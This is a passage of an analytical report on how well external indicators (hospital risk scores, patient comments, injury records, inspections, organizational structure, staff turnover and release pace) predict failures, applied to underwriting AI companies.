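Griffiths and colleagues compared each trust's latest score with the rating it received at its next inspection. Large teams of inspectors, clinicians and people with experience of using care visited the trusts and rated them Outstanding, Good, Requires improvement or Inadequate. The study covers 103 inspections of 90 trusts between October 2013 and September 2015. It counts the top three risk bands as high risk, following the CQC's own practice.

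| | Requires improvement or Inadequate | Good or Outstanding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 39 | 11 | 50 |
| Low risk | 43 | 10 | 53 |
| Total | 82 | 21 | 103 |

The score agreed with the inspectors in 49 of the 103 cases, or 47.6%. Accuracy is as misleading here as it was for Finley's tornado forecasts, because calling every trust poor would have been right 80% of the time. The tool flagged only 50 trusts when 82 were poor, so even a perfect ranking would have reached 69% accuracy, and picking 50 trusts at random would have reached about 49%. On Peirce's measure the tool scores −0.05, slightly below the average of zero for random picks, so the score was useless for separating good trusts from poor ones.

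The risk score did slightly better at finding the worst trusts. Of the 27 trusts in the highest risk band, 6 were rated Inadequate (22%), compared with 7 of the other 76 (9%). If the score were unrelated to the ratings, a difference this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Thirteen Inadequate trusts are too few to distinguish a weak signal from none. The distinction may not matter much in practice, since an inspectorate that visited only the highest band would have missed 7 of the 13.

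All of these figures measure agreement with inspectors. The study did not count patients who came to harm, so it cannot show whether the indicators or the inspectors were right when they disagreed. Griffiths and colleagues consider several explanations for the disagreement, including that the indicators were poor, that the inspectors' ratings were unreliable, and that the two were assessing different things.

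*Accounting for failure* (Beaussier, Demeritt and colleagues, 2016), which included interviews with 15 senior people involved in regulating the quality of care, gives reasons to doubt both inspections and indicators. Hospital data usually arrived many months late. Most figures covered a whole trust, so good results at one site could hide a dangerous ward at another. The share of staff with a flu vaccination counted as much as the number of "never events", such as operating on the wrong part of the body. A trust with elevated risk on six of the most serious indicators and no risk on the other 144 would therefore get 12 points out of 300, or 4%, and count as low risk.

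The CQC also usually based a trust's points on its distance from the average, so a trust with very long waiting lists would look excellent if lists elsewhere were longer. The z-scores in the earlier example of three AI companies have the same weakness. They can be used to rank the companies, but not to tell whether all three are dangerous.

The interviewees were nearly as critical of the inspections. One official pointed out that inspectors see perhaps 1% of the care that a hospital delivers and would have to be very lucky to notice care that is only sometimes bad. A retired senior regulator called the idea of measuring quality through visits "completely ludicrous". Another informant said that hospitals gave inspectors special treatment, which unannounced visits helped to counter.

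Before Intelligent Monitoring, the CQC used a more elaborate score, with about 1,400 indicators and complicated weights. According to Beaussier and colleagues, this earlier system missed several scandals and was so complex that it had little influence on inspectors.

*Evidence on what works in regulating health and social care* (Fenney, Baylis and colleagues, 2025), a review that the CQC commissioned from the King's Fund, a health charity, describes further studies in which Intelligent Monitoring predicted ratings poorly for hospital trusts and for family doctors' practices. It also describes a more promising test by one of the CQC's predecessors. Inspectors visited some trusts because of their risk indicators and others at random, and found more breaches of standards in the first group. However, the inspectors knew which trusts were in which group, so they may have looked harder for breaches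 where they expected to find them.

### What patients noticed

Griffiths later tested a different kind of indicator, online comments about hospitals. In *Wisdom of patients*, Griffiths and Leaver (2017) collected comments from the National Health Service's review site, Facebook and Twitter, and rated each from one to five stars. Most tweets that mention a hospital have nothing to do with care, so they sorted about 23,000 by hand, trained a program on the result, and kept 20,914 of the 1.3 million they had collected. A hospital's score on any day was its average rating over the previous 90 days.

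Across 456 inspections of hospitals and trusts, better comments tended to precede better ratings. Among the 262 inspections of individual hospitals, 70 of the 80 with the lowest comment scores led to a rating of Inadequate or Requires improvement, a precision of 87.5% compared with a base rate of 72%. For whole trusts, the figures were 86% and 71%. An inspectorate that used the comments to choose its visits would have wasted fewer of them than one that chose at random.

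However, the improvement was mostly in separating good trusts from poor ones. The 50 trusts with the worst comments, about a quarter of the total, included 9 of the 22 rated Inadequate, or 41%. Intelligent Monitoring's highest band also contained about a quarter of the trusts in its study and included 46% of the Inadequate ones. The two studies covered different inspections and each had few Inadequate trusts, so the small gap between these percentages isn't meaningful, but there is no sign that patients were better at identifying the very worst trusts. Griffiths and Leaver suggest that patients may have been unable to see some of the faults in badly rated hospitals.

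The outcome to be predicted was again the inspectors' rating. Griffiths and Leaver acknowledge that inspectors might pay too much attention to patient satisfaction. In that case, the comments would predict the ratings well even if neither had much to do with clinical safety.

The Care Quality Commission (CQC) has since moved to a mixture of formulas, old ratings and judgment. *Risk Categorisation*, its March 2026 description of the system, says that the system produces about 46,000 scores a month, each Medium, High or Very High. Separate statistical models feed into the scores for adult social care, general practice, independent healthcare, and urgent and emergency care. For everything else, the score depends on fixed rules about the last rating. A service counts as Very High, for example, if it is rated Inadequate, or if it registered at least two years ago and still has no rating. Inspectors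 use the categories to decide which services to assess first, and they can override a score if they have local information.

These rules treat an old rating as a risk in itself, which fits the evidence from banking, but they allow much more time. Where there is no statistical model, a Good rating can stand for six years before its age moves the service up to High, whereas the bank ratings lost their advantage in less than a year. The CQC checks its categories against later inspection ratings, so it is still judging them by inspectors' opinions. Fenney and colleagues found no published evaluation of CQC Insight, the analysis that replaced Intelligent Monitoring.

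### Predicting injuries at work

From 1999 to 2014, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) chose many of its inspections by one simple indicator, a workplace's past injury rate. It surveyed tens of thousands of workplaces in dangerous industries and each year put about 3,500 on a first list and about 7,000 others on a second. Between 2001 and 2010, workplaces on the first list had reported an average of 12.8 injuries per 100 full-time workers, counting only injuries that forced someone to take time off, change jobs or do restricted work. The average for all private workplaces was 2.3.

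Many local OSHA offices couldn't inspect every workplace on their lists, so OSHA's software picked some at random. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) used this random selection as an experiment. The sample has 16,141 cases, each a workplace on one year's list, and OSHA assigned 6,977 of them to inspection. On average, an inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9%.

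Johnson and colleagues then tested how well records alone could predict injuries by training a machine-learning model on half of the sample and applying it to the other half. The inputs included location, industry, age, number of employees, past inspections and complaints, a score for how promptly the firm paid its bills, and several years of injury figures. Among workplaces that OSHA had not assigned to inspection, the model explained 68% of the variation in the yearly number of serious injuries, according to their appendix. It did equally well on workplaces outside the randomized sample.

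That is impressive for a forecast that needs no visit, but part of it comes from workplace size, which was one of the model's inputs. A warehouse with 2,000 workers will usually have more injuries than one with 50.

The model was most valuable for choosing where to inspect. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024) finds that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections by choosing the workplaces where inspections would reduce injuries most. Choosing those where the model predicted the most injuries would have prevented nearly as many. The potential gain was up to 16,000 fewer injured workers over a decade. Hindsight doesn't explain the result, because the benefits were similar when Johnson and colleagues fitted the models only to data from 2001 to 2006 and used them to choose among workplaces on the lists from 2007 to 2010.

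Regulators want to prevent injuries as well as predict them, and inspections may not help most at the most dangerous workplaces. In this case, it made little practical difference whether workplaces were chosen by how dangerous they were or by how much a visit would help. The same might not hold for AI companies, because some of the riskiest may also be the least willing to change.

OSHA's own rule was a poor forecast partly because it used old data. The 2008 list, for example, relied on injuries from 2006. Johnson and colleagues argue that workplaces with bad records in the past may not be the most hazardous when the inspector arrives. Their study did not test whether an inspector's findings predict later injuries, so it can't be used to compare the predictive accuracy of formulas and inspections. It does show that a tested formula can predict much better than a single raw indicator. It also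 shows that inspections are worth paying for even if they predict nothing, because they reduce injuries, which a formula can't do by itself.

Employers report their own injury figures, and they have some reason to leave injuries out if high figures bring inspectors. OSHA's audits found little misreporting, but other surveys show that some injuries never reach the official count. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* criticizes targeting by injury rate alone because it sends inspectors to many firms that comply fully, while missing firms that report inaccurately or whose hazards have not yet seriously hurt anyone. OSHA's current program tries to catch firms that report inaccurately. It can select a workplace because its injury rate is far below its industry's average or because it failed to submit its figures (Claims Journal, 2025). An underwriter could likewise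 look more closely at an AI company with a billion users and no reported incidents.

### Familiar inspectors and product recalls

The best evidence for inspections comes from medical device factories. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) studied whether the results of inspections by the US Food and Drug Administration predicted later product recalls. The data cover 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls between 2000 and 2006. An inspection could end in no action, a request for voluntary action, or official action.

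They used a hazard model, which estimates how various facts raise or lower the rate of recalls over time. The model included simple facts about each plant, such as its recent recalls and the number of products it made. With these held constant, the recall rate after an inspection that ended in no action was about a third lower than after one that ended in official action. The inspections therefore helped predict recalls beyond what the plant's record could.

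Simple indicators also predicted recalls. In the same version of the model, having ten more recalls in the previous three years was associated with a recall rate roughly 20% higher, and having twice as many products was associated with a rate about 12% higher. The link with product count partly reflects exposure again, because a plant with more products has more that can go wrong. Inspections may also predict recalls partly because a bad inspection could itself lead a company to recall a product.

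Inspection results became unreliable predictors of recalls when the same investigator kept returning to a plant. A clean result from an investigator new to the plant predicted fewer recalls, but after a few visits by the same person it no longer did. Compared with an investigator's first visit, the recall rate was also 21% higher after the second visit and 57% higher after the third, whatever the inspection had found.

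Ball and colleagues found that neither a plant's recent recalls nor its previous inspection result predicted how often an investigator had been there, which is evidence against the explanation that the agency sends the same people back to troubled plants. In 73% of cases the investigator had also carried out the previous inspection, and these back-to-back visits were associated with more recalls. When somebody else had inspected the plant in between, a return visit was associated with fewer recalls, so knowing the plant does not seem to be the problem. An investigator who has just been there may look for what they found last time, or may have become friendly with the staff, and a colleague's intervening report may correct for this.

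Ball and colleagues recommend rotating investigators or changing the order of their visits. An insurer or regulator that orders yearly assessments of the same few AI companies could do this at almost no cost if there are enough qualified assessors.

### Why some external scores worked

The bank formula and Intelligent Monitoring both applied arithmetic to routine figures, but the bank formula caught nearly nine in ten failures, while Intelligent Monitoring gave regulators almost no information. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that equal weights may have obscured the useful indicators. That may be part of the explanation, but the CQC's earlier system used elaborate weights and also had disappointing results. Dawes's equal-weight rules used a few facts that experts had good reason to think relevant. A list of 150 indicators can easily include dozens that have little to do with the quality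 of care, and each adds noise to the total.

Testing against past outcomes would have helped to remove them. Cole and Gunther could check their seven ratios against two years of bank failures before making any forecasts. The CQC introduced both its new inspections and its new score in 2013, so it had no past ratings of the same kind to test the indicators on. The OSHA study gives some idea of the value of testing, because the agency already had most of the injury records used in the model, and the gain came largely from learning how to combine them with other facts.

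The results also depend on who measures the outcome. Bank failures, injuries and recalls are events, although none is fully independent of the regulator or the company. For example, regulators decide when to close a failing bank. A hospital rating is an expert's opinion, and when a score differs from it, there is no way to tell which is wrong. Testing simple indicators of AI safety against the grades in the *AI Safety Index* has the same problem. If the two don't match, either the indicators or the grades might be bad predictors of incidents.

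Fresher data probably explains part of the difference too. Banks' accounts reached regulators within about ten weeks of the end of each quarter, and patients' comments were never more than 90 days old. Intelligent Monitoring used figures that were often many months out of date, and the CQC published new scores only five times in 19 months. The cases differ in too many ways to tell how much each difference contributed. For instance, the comments were available for individual hospitals, while most of the older indicators covered whole trusts.

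Another difference is less encouraging for the four indicators of AI companies. Banks' capital and workplaces' injury records, like the ratio that predicted bankruptcy among Libby's firms, measure something very close to the outcome. The four indicators seem less direct, more like flu vaccination in a hospital. The closest equivalent of an injury record is a company's own history of incidents. An underwriter should probably add that history to the list before any of the four, adjusting for how many people use the company's products and how readily it reports problems.

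## Organizational structure and staff turnover as predictors

Researchers have tested organizational structure and staff turnover as predictors mainly in software teams and nursing homes. In the best-known test of structure, a formula accurately predicted which parts of Windows Vista would fail, using little more than Microsoft's organization chart and a record of who had edited the code. Outsiders don't have that data, but they can observe turnover more easily. The strongest studies of turnover followed thousands of American nursing homes through periods of high and low turnover. The link between turnover and later problems is small in nursing homes and inconsistent in software.

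### Predicting failures from an organization chart

In *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, Nagappan, Murphy and Basili (2008) asked whether the way engineers were organized could predict which binaries in Windows Vista would fail after release. Vista consisted of 3,404 binaries, the compiled files that make up a program, and several thousand engineers worked on it. The computer scientist Fred Brooks had argued decades earlier that putting more people on the same code creates more chances for misunderstanding. N engineers form N × (N − 1) ÷ 2 pairs who may need to talk to each other, so 32 engineers form 496 pairs.

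The researchers calculated eight measures for each binary from Microsoft's personnel records and edit history. They illustrate the measures with an invented company of 100 people in three divisions, where 32 engineers have edited one binary 250 times. The binary's owner is the lowest-ranking manager whose staff made more than 75% of the edits. In the example, the owner's staff made 190 of the 250 edits.

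| Measure | Value in the example | Riskier when |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers who edited the binary and still work at the company | 32 | High |
| Engineers who edited it and left before the release | 0 | High |
| Number of edits | 250 | High |
| How far down the organization chart the owner is | Level 2 | Low |
| Size of the owner's team as a share of its division | 7 of 30 (23%) | High |
| Share of edits that came from the owner's division | 200 of 250 (80%) | Low |
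| Share of the editing engineers who are on the owner's team | 5 of 32 (16%) | Low |
| Divisions that made more than 10% of the edits | 2 | High |

A binary counted as failure-prone if its failures in the first six months after release reached a statistical cutoff. The formula was a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability. Nagappan and his colleagues fitted the weights to a random two-thirds of the binaries, then flagged every binary in the remaining third that had a predicted probability above 50%. They repeated this with 50 random splits. Precision was 86.2% and recall was 84.0%.

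They also built formulas from five kinds of evidence that software engineers more commonly use: code churn (how much the code had changed), the code's complexity, its dependencies on other code, how much of it the tests covered, and the number of bugs found before release. The formula based on organizational structure had higher precision and recall than any of these five.

Caglayan, Turhan and colleagues later applied the same method to a different product, part of a large commercial database system, with less favorable results (*Merits of Organizational Metrics in Defect Prediction*, 2015). They made predictions for 4,855 individual functions, which are much smaller than binaries, rather than for files, because nearly every file had at least one defect.

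| Evidence in the formula | Vista: precision | Vista: recall | Database: precision | Database: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organizational structure | 86.2% | 84.0% | 66.2% | 73.1% |
| Code churn | 78.6% | 79.9% | 62.9% | 61.6% |
| Code complexity | 79.3% | 66.0% | 61% | 80.9% |
| Bugs found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% | 70.8% | 99.0% |
| Dependencies | 74.4% | 69.9% | not tested | not tested |
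| Test coverage | 83.8% | 54.4% | not tested | not tested |

Measures of organizational structure again predicted better than code churn, but the number of bugs found before release was a better predictor overall. (The paper's text reverses the two figures for those bugs.) Only four of the structural measures helped: the number of engineers, the number of edits, and the two measures of the owner's team. Caglayan and colleagues could not test departures as a predictor because no developer left during the study period.

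They also point out that the number of engineers and the number of edits, which had a correlation of 0.84, might both measure churn. The Vista study used the number of edits in both its structure formula and its churn formula. Some of the predictive power credited to structure may therefore come from repeated changes to the code. *Change Bursts as Defect Predictors* (2010) is consistent with this. It reports precision and recall well above 90% on Vista, using a formula that looked for code that had changed repeatedly within a short period.

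An outsider can usually find out where a company's offices are, though not who edits what. The evidence on whether location affects software quality is mixed. Bird, Nagappan and colleagues (2009), in *Does distributed development affect software quality?*, compared Vista binaries built by teams in one place with those built by teams in several. The difference in failures was negligible, and it shrank further once they accounted for the number of developers. But the software researcher Audris Mockus studied another company and found that spreading the work across sites lowered quality.

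A more basic limitation for an underwriter is that the Vista result compares parts of one product. All 3,404 binaries were made under the same board, shareholders and chief executive, so the result can't show whether a company with an independent board is safer than one without. The researchers also tested the formula only on other binaries from the same release, not on the next version of Windows or at another company.

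The study may be more useful to someone doing a detailed assessment. Nagappan and colleagues estimate that the method works for teams with as few as 30 engineers and three levels of management. An assessor with access to an AI company's personnel records and edit history could calculate the eight measures for each of the company's safety-critical systems and use them to decide which systems to examine closely. Hardly any AI assessments apply a formula to inside information in this way.

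### Lost knowledge or a symptom of trouble

Departures can cause failures because people take knowledge with them. Whoever inherits the code may not know why it works as it does or why someone fixed a bug in a particular way. Few people may have this knowledge even in a huge organization. Among Windows Vista binaries that had shipped in an earlier version of Windows, the average binary had 31 engineers, only two of whom had worked on it for the previous release, Windows Server 2003.

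Departures can also be a symptom of poor quality. Gandhi, who has studied turnover in nursing homes, told McKnight's Long-Term Care News that staff may leave low-quality homes because of the same things that make them low-quality.

Some turnover could also help. *Impact of Developer Turnover on Quality in Open-Source Software* (Foucault, Palyart and colleagues, 2015) describes theories in which the most dissatisfied people leave and the remaining team works better, or in which newcomers replace outdated knowledge. All of these effects could operate at once, so only data can settle which dominates, and the data from software projects conflict.

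| Study | Setting | When more people left | When more people joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mockus (2010) | Switching software at Avaya, during layoffs and outsourcing | More defects | No increase in defects |
| Donadelli and colleagues | Google Chrome, during rapid growth | Fewer defects | Fewer defects |
| Foucault and colleagues | Five open-source projects | No clear link | More bug fixes |

Aranda (2011), in *Organizational Volatility and Its Effects on Software*, reviews Mockus's Avaya study. Measures of organizational change explained over 20% of the variation in how fault-prone the code was, although the code's technical complexity mattered more. Aranda suggests that newcomers did no damage because they started on simple tasks. Donadelli, Zhu and Rigby (2015), in *Organizational Volatility and Post-release Defects*, tried to reproduce the finding on Chrome. After adjusting for how many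 developers shared each part of the code, they got the opposite result for departures, which they called unexpected.

The link between newcomers' work and more bug fixes in open-source projects is weaker than it looks. It was statistically clear in only three of the five projects, and in four of the five, work by developers who had stayed throughout was also linked to more bug fixes. Busy parts of a program may need more fixes, whoever works on them.

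*Oops!...I did it again* (Hoess, Paradis and colleagues, 2025) reran that study with four other programs for extracting data from the same kind of public code history. Only one of the four supported the original conclusion that outside turnover goes with lower quality. Some causes of the disagreement were trivial. For example, two of the programs recognized Python files by their file name ending, and missed most of one project's modules because many of the files lacked it. These histories record a name and a date for every edit. An underwriter who uses news stories and online profiles to count departures has far worse data, and should expect the count to depend even more on how they collect it.

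An equal-weight rule works only if we know whether each indicator raises or lowers the risk, so the disagreement over the direction of turnover's effect is a serious problem. The difference between Avaya and Chrome suggests that the direction may depend on why people leave. Departures during layoffs might remove people the organization still needs, while a growing team might absorb departures easily. Of the three settings, Chrome looks most like a large AI company, and it is the one where departures went along with fewer defects.

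### Following nursing homes over time

Nursing homes are better evidence than pieces of software in one respect, because each home is a separate organization with its own management. There are also about 15,000 of them in the United States, and since 2017 they have had to submit daily staffing records from their payrolls.

Early studies compared nursing homes with one another. *Staff Turnover and Quality of Care in Nursing Homes* (Castle and Engberg, 2005) used turnover figures from 354 homes in four states. Average one-year turnover was 85.8% for nurse aides and licensed practical nurses and 55.4% for registered nurses. Quality was lower where turnover was higher, but the relationship was not linear. Most of the decline in quality came between low and moderate turnover for registered nurses, and between moderate and high turnover for the other staff.

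Comparisons like this don't by themselves show that turnover harms care. Turnover tends to be higher in nursing homes that are for-profit, belong to a chain or depend on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. A poorly funded home may lose staff because it pays badly and give worse care because it buys less equipment.

*Health Care Staff Turnover and Quality of Care at Nursing Homes* (2023), published in the journal *JAMA Internal Medicine*, avoids much of this problem by comparing each home with itself. It combines payroll records of 1.06 billion shifts with inspection results from 2017 to 2019, and its final sample covers 13,826 homes. In simplified form, its model is

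citations = level for this home + level for this period + b × turnover

The home's own level absorbs everything about the home that stays the same, such as its location or a long-standing shortage of money. The level for the period absorbs changes that affect all homes at once, such as a stricter national inspection policy. So b shows whether a home gets more citations than usual when its turnover is higher than usual. The researchers also held constant total staff numbers and administrator turnover.

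The nursing home study measured turnover as the share of hours worked by people hired in the last 90 days, which averaged 15.0% for nursing staff. When that share was 10 percentage points higher in the two weeks before an inspection, the home received 0.241 more citations on average (95% confidence interval 0.084 to 0.399). The average inspection produced 5.98 citations, so the increase is about 4%. A home that went from 15% to 25% new staff, a big change, could expect roughly one extra citation every four inspections.

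Measures of quality that don't come from inspectors also got worse when turnover rose. This matters because inspectors might have been quicker to find fault when they saw unfamiliar staff who seemed unsure of the routine. A 10-point rise in turnover went with a fall of 0.035 standard deviations in measures based on resident assessments and 0.020 in measures based on insurance claims, both of which are very small. *Association between nursing home staff turnover and infection control citations*, which used a similar design at 12,550 homes, also found that homes were more likely to be cited when more of their staff were new.

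Comparing a home with itself over time doesn't control for causes that change at the same time as turnover. If a new manager cuts pay and stops buying protective equipment in the same month, some nurses will leave and care will get worse, and the estimated effect of turnover will include part of that decline.

The design of the *JAMA Internal Medicine* study, which removes lasting differences between homes, is still better than comparing different homes for finding out whether turnover does harm. But an insurer only needs to predict harm, and those differences help it do so.

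Comparisons between homes that adjust for other known facts don't show a strong link either. In *Invisible staffing churn in nursing homes*, Petterson, Winter and colleagues (2026) adjusted for ownership, size, location, staffing and other features. They found that residents of a home whose turnover was one standard deviation higher had about 8% higher odds of needing more help with daily activities. If turnover were as strongly linked to AI incidents, one standard deviation more turnover would raise a company's chance of an incident from 10% to about 10.7%. If an incident costs $10 million, the insurer should charge roughly $70,000 more a year. Turnover may be worth collecting when the figure is free, but it would rarely change which company looks most dangerous.

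### Which departures count

Petterson and colleagues were mainly interested in how to count turnover. The agency that runs Medicare publishes a turnover rate for each nursing home and has used it in the homes' star ratings since July 2022. The rate leaves out anyone who worked fewer than 120 hours in their first 90 days, to exclude people who only cover an occasional shift. By the end of the study, this rule excluded 46% of newly hired nursing staff, including regular employees who quit almost immediately.

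When the researchers counted all staff, only 30% of homes stayed in the same tenth of the ranking. Homes that relied on contract staff were especially likely to look less stable. Yet the official rate and the full count had nearly the same association with quality of care. Either measure would therefore work for studying the average effect of turnover, but switching between them could greatly change a ranking of particular homes, which is the kind of ranking an underwriter makes of AI companies.

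Retention, the share of staff who stay, can also provide information that turnover doesn't. A nursing home with 100 jobs could lose 50 people in a year because half of its staff left once, or because ten difficult jobs each changed hands five times. Turnover is 50% in both cases, but 50 people stayed in the first and 90 in the second. Castle, Hyer and Harris (2019), in *The Influence of Staff Retention on Nursing Home Quality*, found that homes with more long-serving nurse aides had fewer citations, even after controlling for turnover.

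The difference matters even more for fast-growing companies. In this invented example, two AI companies each start the year with 1,000 employees.

| | Company that doubles in size | Company that stays the same size |
|---|---|---|
| Employees in January | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Of these, left during the year | 150 | 150 |
| New employees hired | 1,500 | 150 |
| Of these, left during the year | 50 | 0 |
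| Employees in December | 2,300 | 1,000 |
| Turnover (departures ÷ average number of employees) | 12% | 15% |
| January employees who stayed | 85% | 85% |
| December employees with at least a year's experience | 37% | 85% |

The fast-growing company has the lower turnover rate because hiring increased its headcount, even though it lost just as many experienced people, plus another 50 people. By December, nearly two-thirds of its staff are new. To avoid being misled by this rate, an underwriter can list the senior staff in January and check in December how many are still there. The share of recent hires, which is close to what the *JAMA Internal Medicine* study measured, is also worth recording.

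### The structure of AI companies, seen from outside

An outsider can usually find out an AI company's legal form, who elects its directors, and whether anyone outside management can stop a release. OpenAI reorganized in October 2025 so that a nonprofit foundation controls the business, and a safety committee of the foundation's board can halt a release. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of the directors. Both companies are public benefit corporations, a legal form that lets directors balance profit against a public purpose. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, a listed company. Meta's chief executive controls a majority of its shareholder votes.

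Recording a company's organizational structure takes less than an afternoon, but the structure is hard to use as a predictor because hardly any two companies have the same one. If Anthropic had fewer incidents than its competitors, the reason might be its Long-Term Benefit Trust, but it might also be its customers, its products or luck, and no other company has a similar trust to compare it with. Broader categories, such as whether any outside body can block a release, put more companies in each group but treat very different bodies as equivalent.

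Formal powers may not work as written either. In November 2023, the nonprofit board that then controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. An accurate record of the board's powers that October would still have misled readers about who was in charge.

The position of safety staff is another visible feature. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons for AI from disasters such as *Challenger* and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. It recommends dedicated high-level roles for safety personnel and incentives that reward persistent critics, and it warns about constant rushing and cultures where nobody wants bad news. The advice is sensible, but lessons drawn only from failures can't show how well these features predict incidents.

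A job title is also easy to create. The Vista researchers worked out who owned each binary from the edits people had made. The equivalent at an AI company would be a record of how often the safety team asked for a delay and got one, which outsiders rarely see. Until someone tests whether these features predict incidents, an underwriter has better grounds for using them to choose questions to ask the company than for adding them to a score.

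### Departures from AI companies

Published retention figures for AI companies are rough. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks employment profiles, estimated in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's hires were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. If people leave at a steady rate, these figures imply annual losses of about 11% at Anthropic, 12% at Google DeepMind, 18% at OpenAI and 20% at Meta. Castle and Engberg classed anything up to 20% as low turnover, and the nursing-home studies provide little evidence about differences within that range. The two-point gap between Anthropic and Google DeepMind is also too small to be meaningful.

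Company-wide turnover figures also mix people who leave for a better offer with people who leave because they think the company is unsafe. In the best-known case of the latter, the two leaders of OpenAI's team for controlling highly advanced AI left in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote publicly that safety had taken second place to products. His statement was a far more specific warning than two more departures in a turnover figure.

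Companies can easily suppress such warnings. In the same month, journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. The company then dropped the terms. Before that, an outsider could have wrongly assumed that former employees who stayed silent had no complaints. If some companies restrict their former staff more tightly than others, the companies with the most public criticism may only be those that let people speak freely.

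Safety teams can be small, so the number of people who leave them can vary widely by chance, even though counting only these departures excludes irrelevant exits from other teams. Suppose each member of a 20-person team has a 15% chance of leaving in a given year, for reasons unrelated to safety. The team will lose three people on average, but it has a 17% chance of losing five or more. Among nine companies with such teams, one or two would typically lose at least a quarter of their safety staff in a year by chance alone. A company that never had a safety team would also score well on this measure, because it would have no departures to count.

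The reasons people leave are more informative than the number who leave, but they are harder to code. In February 2026, the head of a safeguards research team at Anthropic warned in a public resignation letter that the world was in peril, but did not identify a particular fault in the company's systems. One coder might record this as a safety resignation and another as a personal decision. With so few cases, that choice could move a company several places in a ranking. An underwriter who wants a repeatable score should write down the coding rule before reading the letters.

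When an employee resigns and makes a specific claim, for example that the company skipped a required test before a release, the claim is closer to Meehl's broken leg than to an ordinary indicator, because somebody can check whether it is true. The underwriter should ask the company for the test results before deciding whether to insure it, even if its turnover is low.

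## Release pace and security spending as predictors

Like staff turnover, release pace is hard to interpret because a high figure could mean more danger or less. When Mozilla began releasing its Firefox browser every six weeks instead of about once a year, users did not run into significantly more bugs. In surveys, many of the fastest software teams are also among the most reliable. AI companies rarely publish their security spending, and a large budget may only mean that a company is big or has just had a breach. Signs of neglect visible from the internet look more useful. A formula based on them correctly flagged 90% of the organizations that later had a security incident and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest.

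### Two opposite effects of speed

Fast releases can cause incidents by cutting testing short. They can also prevent incidents, because a company that releases often usually changes less each time. If a release with three changes goes wrong, engineers may be able to undo all three the same afternoon, whereas a release with 60 changes gives them 60 possible causes to check.

Frequent releases can even reduce haste. A developer who misses a yearly release must wait a year for the next one, and so is strongly tempted to push in unfinished work, but with six-week releases the wait is only six weeks. *Rapid releases and security*, a blog post about Firefox, makes this argument and adds that security reviewers no longer face twenty in-depth reviews in one month. It concludes that the faster schedule helped security overall.

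### What happened when Firefox sped up

Mozilla released major versions of Firefox about a year apart until version 4, in March 2011, and then switched to the six-week schedule. *Understanding the impact of rapid releases on software quality* (Khomh, Adams and colleagues, 2014) compared crash reports and bug records from before and after the switch. Like the research that compared each nursing home with itself, this approach removes many of the differences between organizations. After an adjustment for the time between releases, the number of bugs found after release hardly differed. Developers fixed bugs faster after the switch, but they fixed a smaller share of them and left the harder ones for later versions. The new versions also crashed sooner after users started them.

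Testing changed more than the bug counts did. In *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing*, Mäntylä, Adams and colleagues studied 312,502 runs of Firefox's mostly manual tests from 2006 to 2012. The table gives medians for all releases, including test versions.

| | Before the switch | After the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Days between releases | 26 | 7 |
| Test runs per day | 51 | 127 |
| Different tests used, per day of the release cycle | 10.7 | 14.0 |
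| Testers, per day of the release cycle | 1.7 | 1.0 |

Rough totals, calculated by multiplying medians, suggest that test runs in a typical release fell from about 1,300 to 900, and the number of different tests from about 280 to 100. Mozilla was testing more intensively each day but covering much less in each release. Mäntylä and colleagues interpret this as a deeper check of the riskiest features. That may be why the number of bugs didn't rise, though a narrower set of tests could also miss unexpected faults.

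Under the six-week release schedule, each new version spent six weeks in each of three test channels, which had roughly 100,000, 1 million and 10 million users, before its public release. At least 18 weeks therefore passed between the first test version and the release. An outsider who took the six weeks between releases as the testing time would have underestimated it by a factor of three.

Faster releases did not always deliver fixes sooner either. *The impact of switching to a rapid release cycle*, which covers 72,114 Firefox issue reports, found that finished fixes took a median of 50 days longer to get into a release than under the old schedule. This weakens the argument that frequent releases limit the harm from a fault, at least for a company with a fixed sequence of test channels.

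*Moving Targets* (Clark, Collis and colleagues, 2014) compared the vulnerabilities reported in the rapid versions of Firefox with those in its slower extended-support versions, which share much of the same code. The rapid versions did not have a higher rate of vulnerabilities. One possible reason is that attackers also need time to learn new code.

This evidence all comes from one browser with thousands of volunteer testers and an unusually orderly release process. It shows that a company can release faster without an obvious loss of quality, but not how often companies do. A count of scheduled releases also misses some rushed changes. *Is It Safe to Uplift This Patch?* (2017) examines urgent Firefox patches that developers move ahead of the normal schedule, and warns that they could introduce new faults. An underwriter might predict incidents better by counting a company's emergency fixes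 than by counting its planned releases.

### What software teams report

DORA, a Google Cloud research program, has surveyed software teams about speed and reliability for more than a decade. Its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) draws on nearly 5,000 responses. About 16% of respondents said their organization released changes several times a day, and 24% said less than once a month. For 38% of respondents, more than 16% of changes caused a problem that needed a repair.

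DORA sorted the teams into seven groups by speed, stability, burnout and other measures. Two groups, together 40% of respondents, were fast and stable. Another 15% were slow and stable, and 17% were slow and unstable. DORA concludes that the trade-off between speed and stability is a myth.

That conclusion is too strong. The fast and stable teams show that a team can be both, but their speed may not be what makes them stable. Good automated tests would make a team both faster and more reliable, and a team that sped up without them might well cause more failures. DORA's example of "speed without stability" is a group that the same report describes as slow. Respondents also rated their own teams, so those who were proud of their team may have rated it highly on both speed and stability.

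Other evidence suggests that speed and failure are largely unrelated. RedMonk (2025), an analyst firm, notes that the share of changes that failed never fitted well with DORA's other measures, two of which measured speed. In DX's *State of AI impact in engineering Q2 report*, the slowest industries, including finance, did report the highest software quality, but industries differ in much more than pace.

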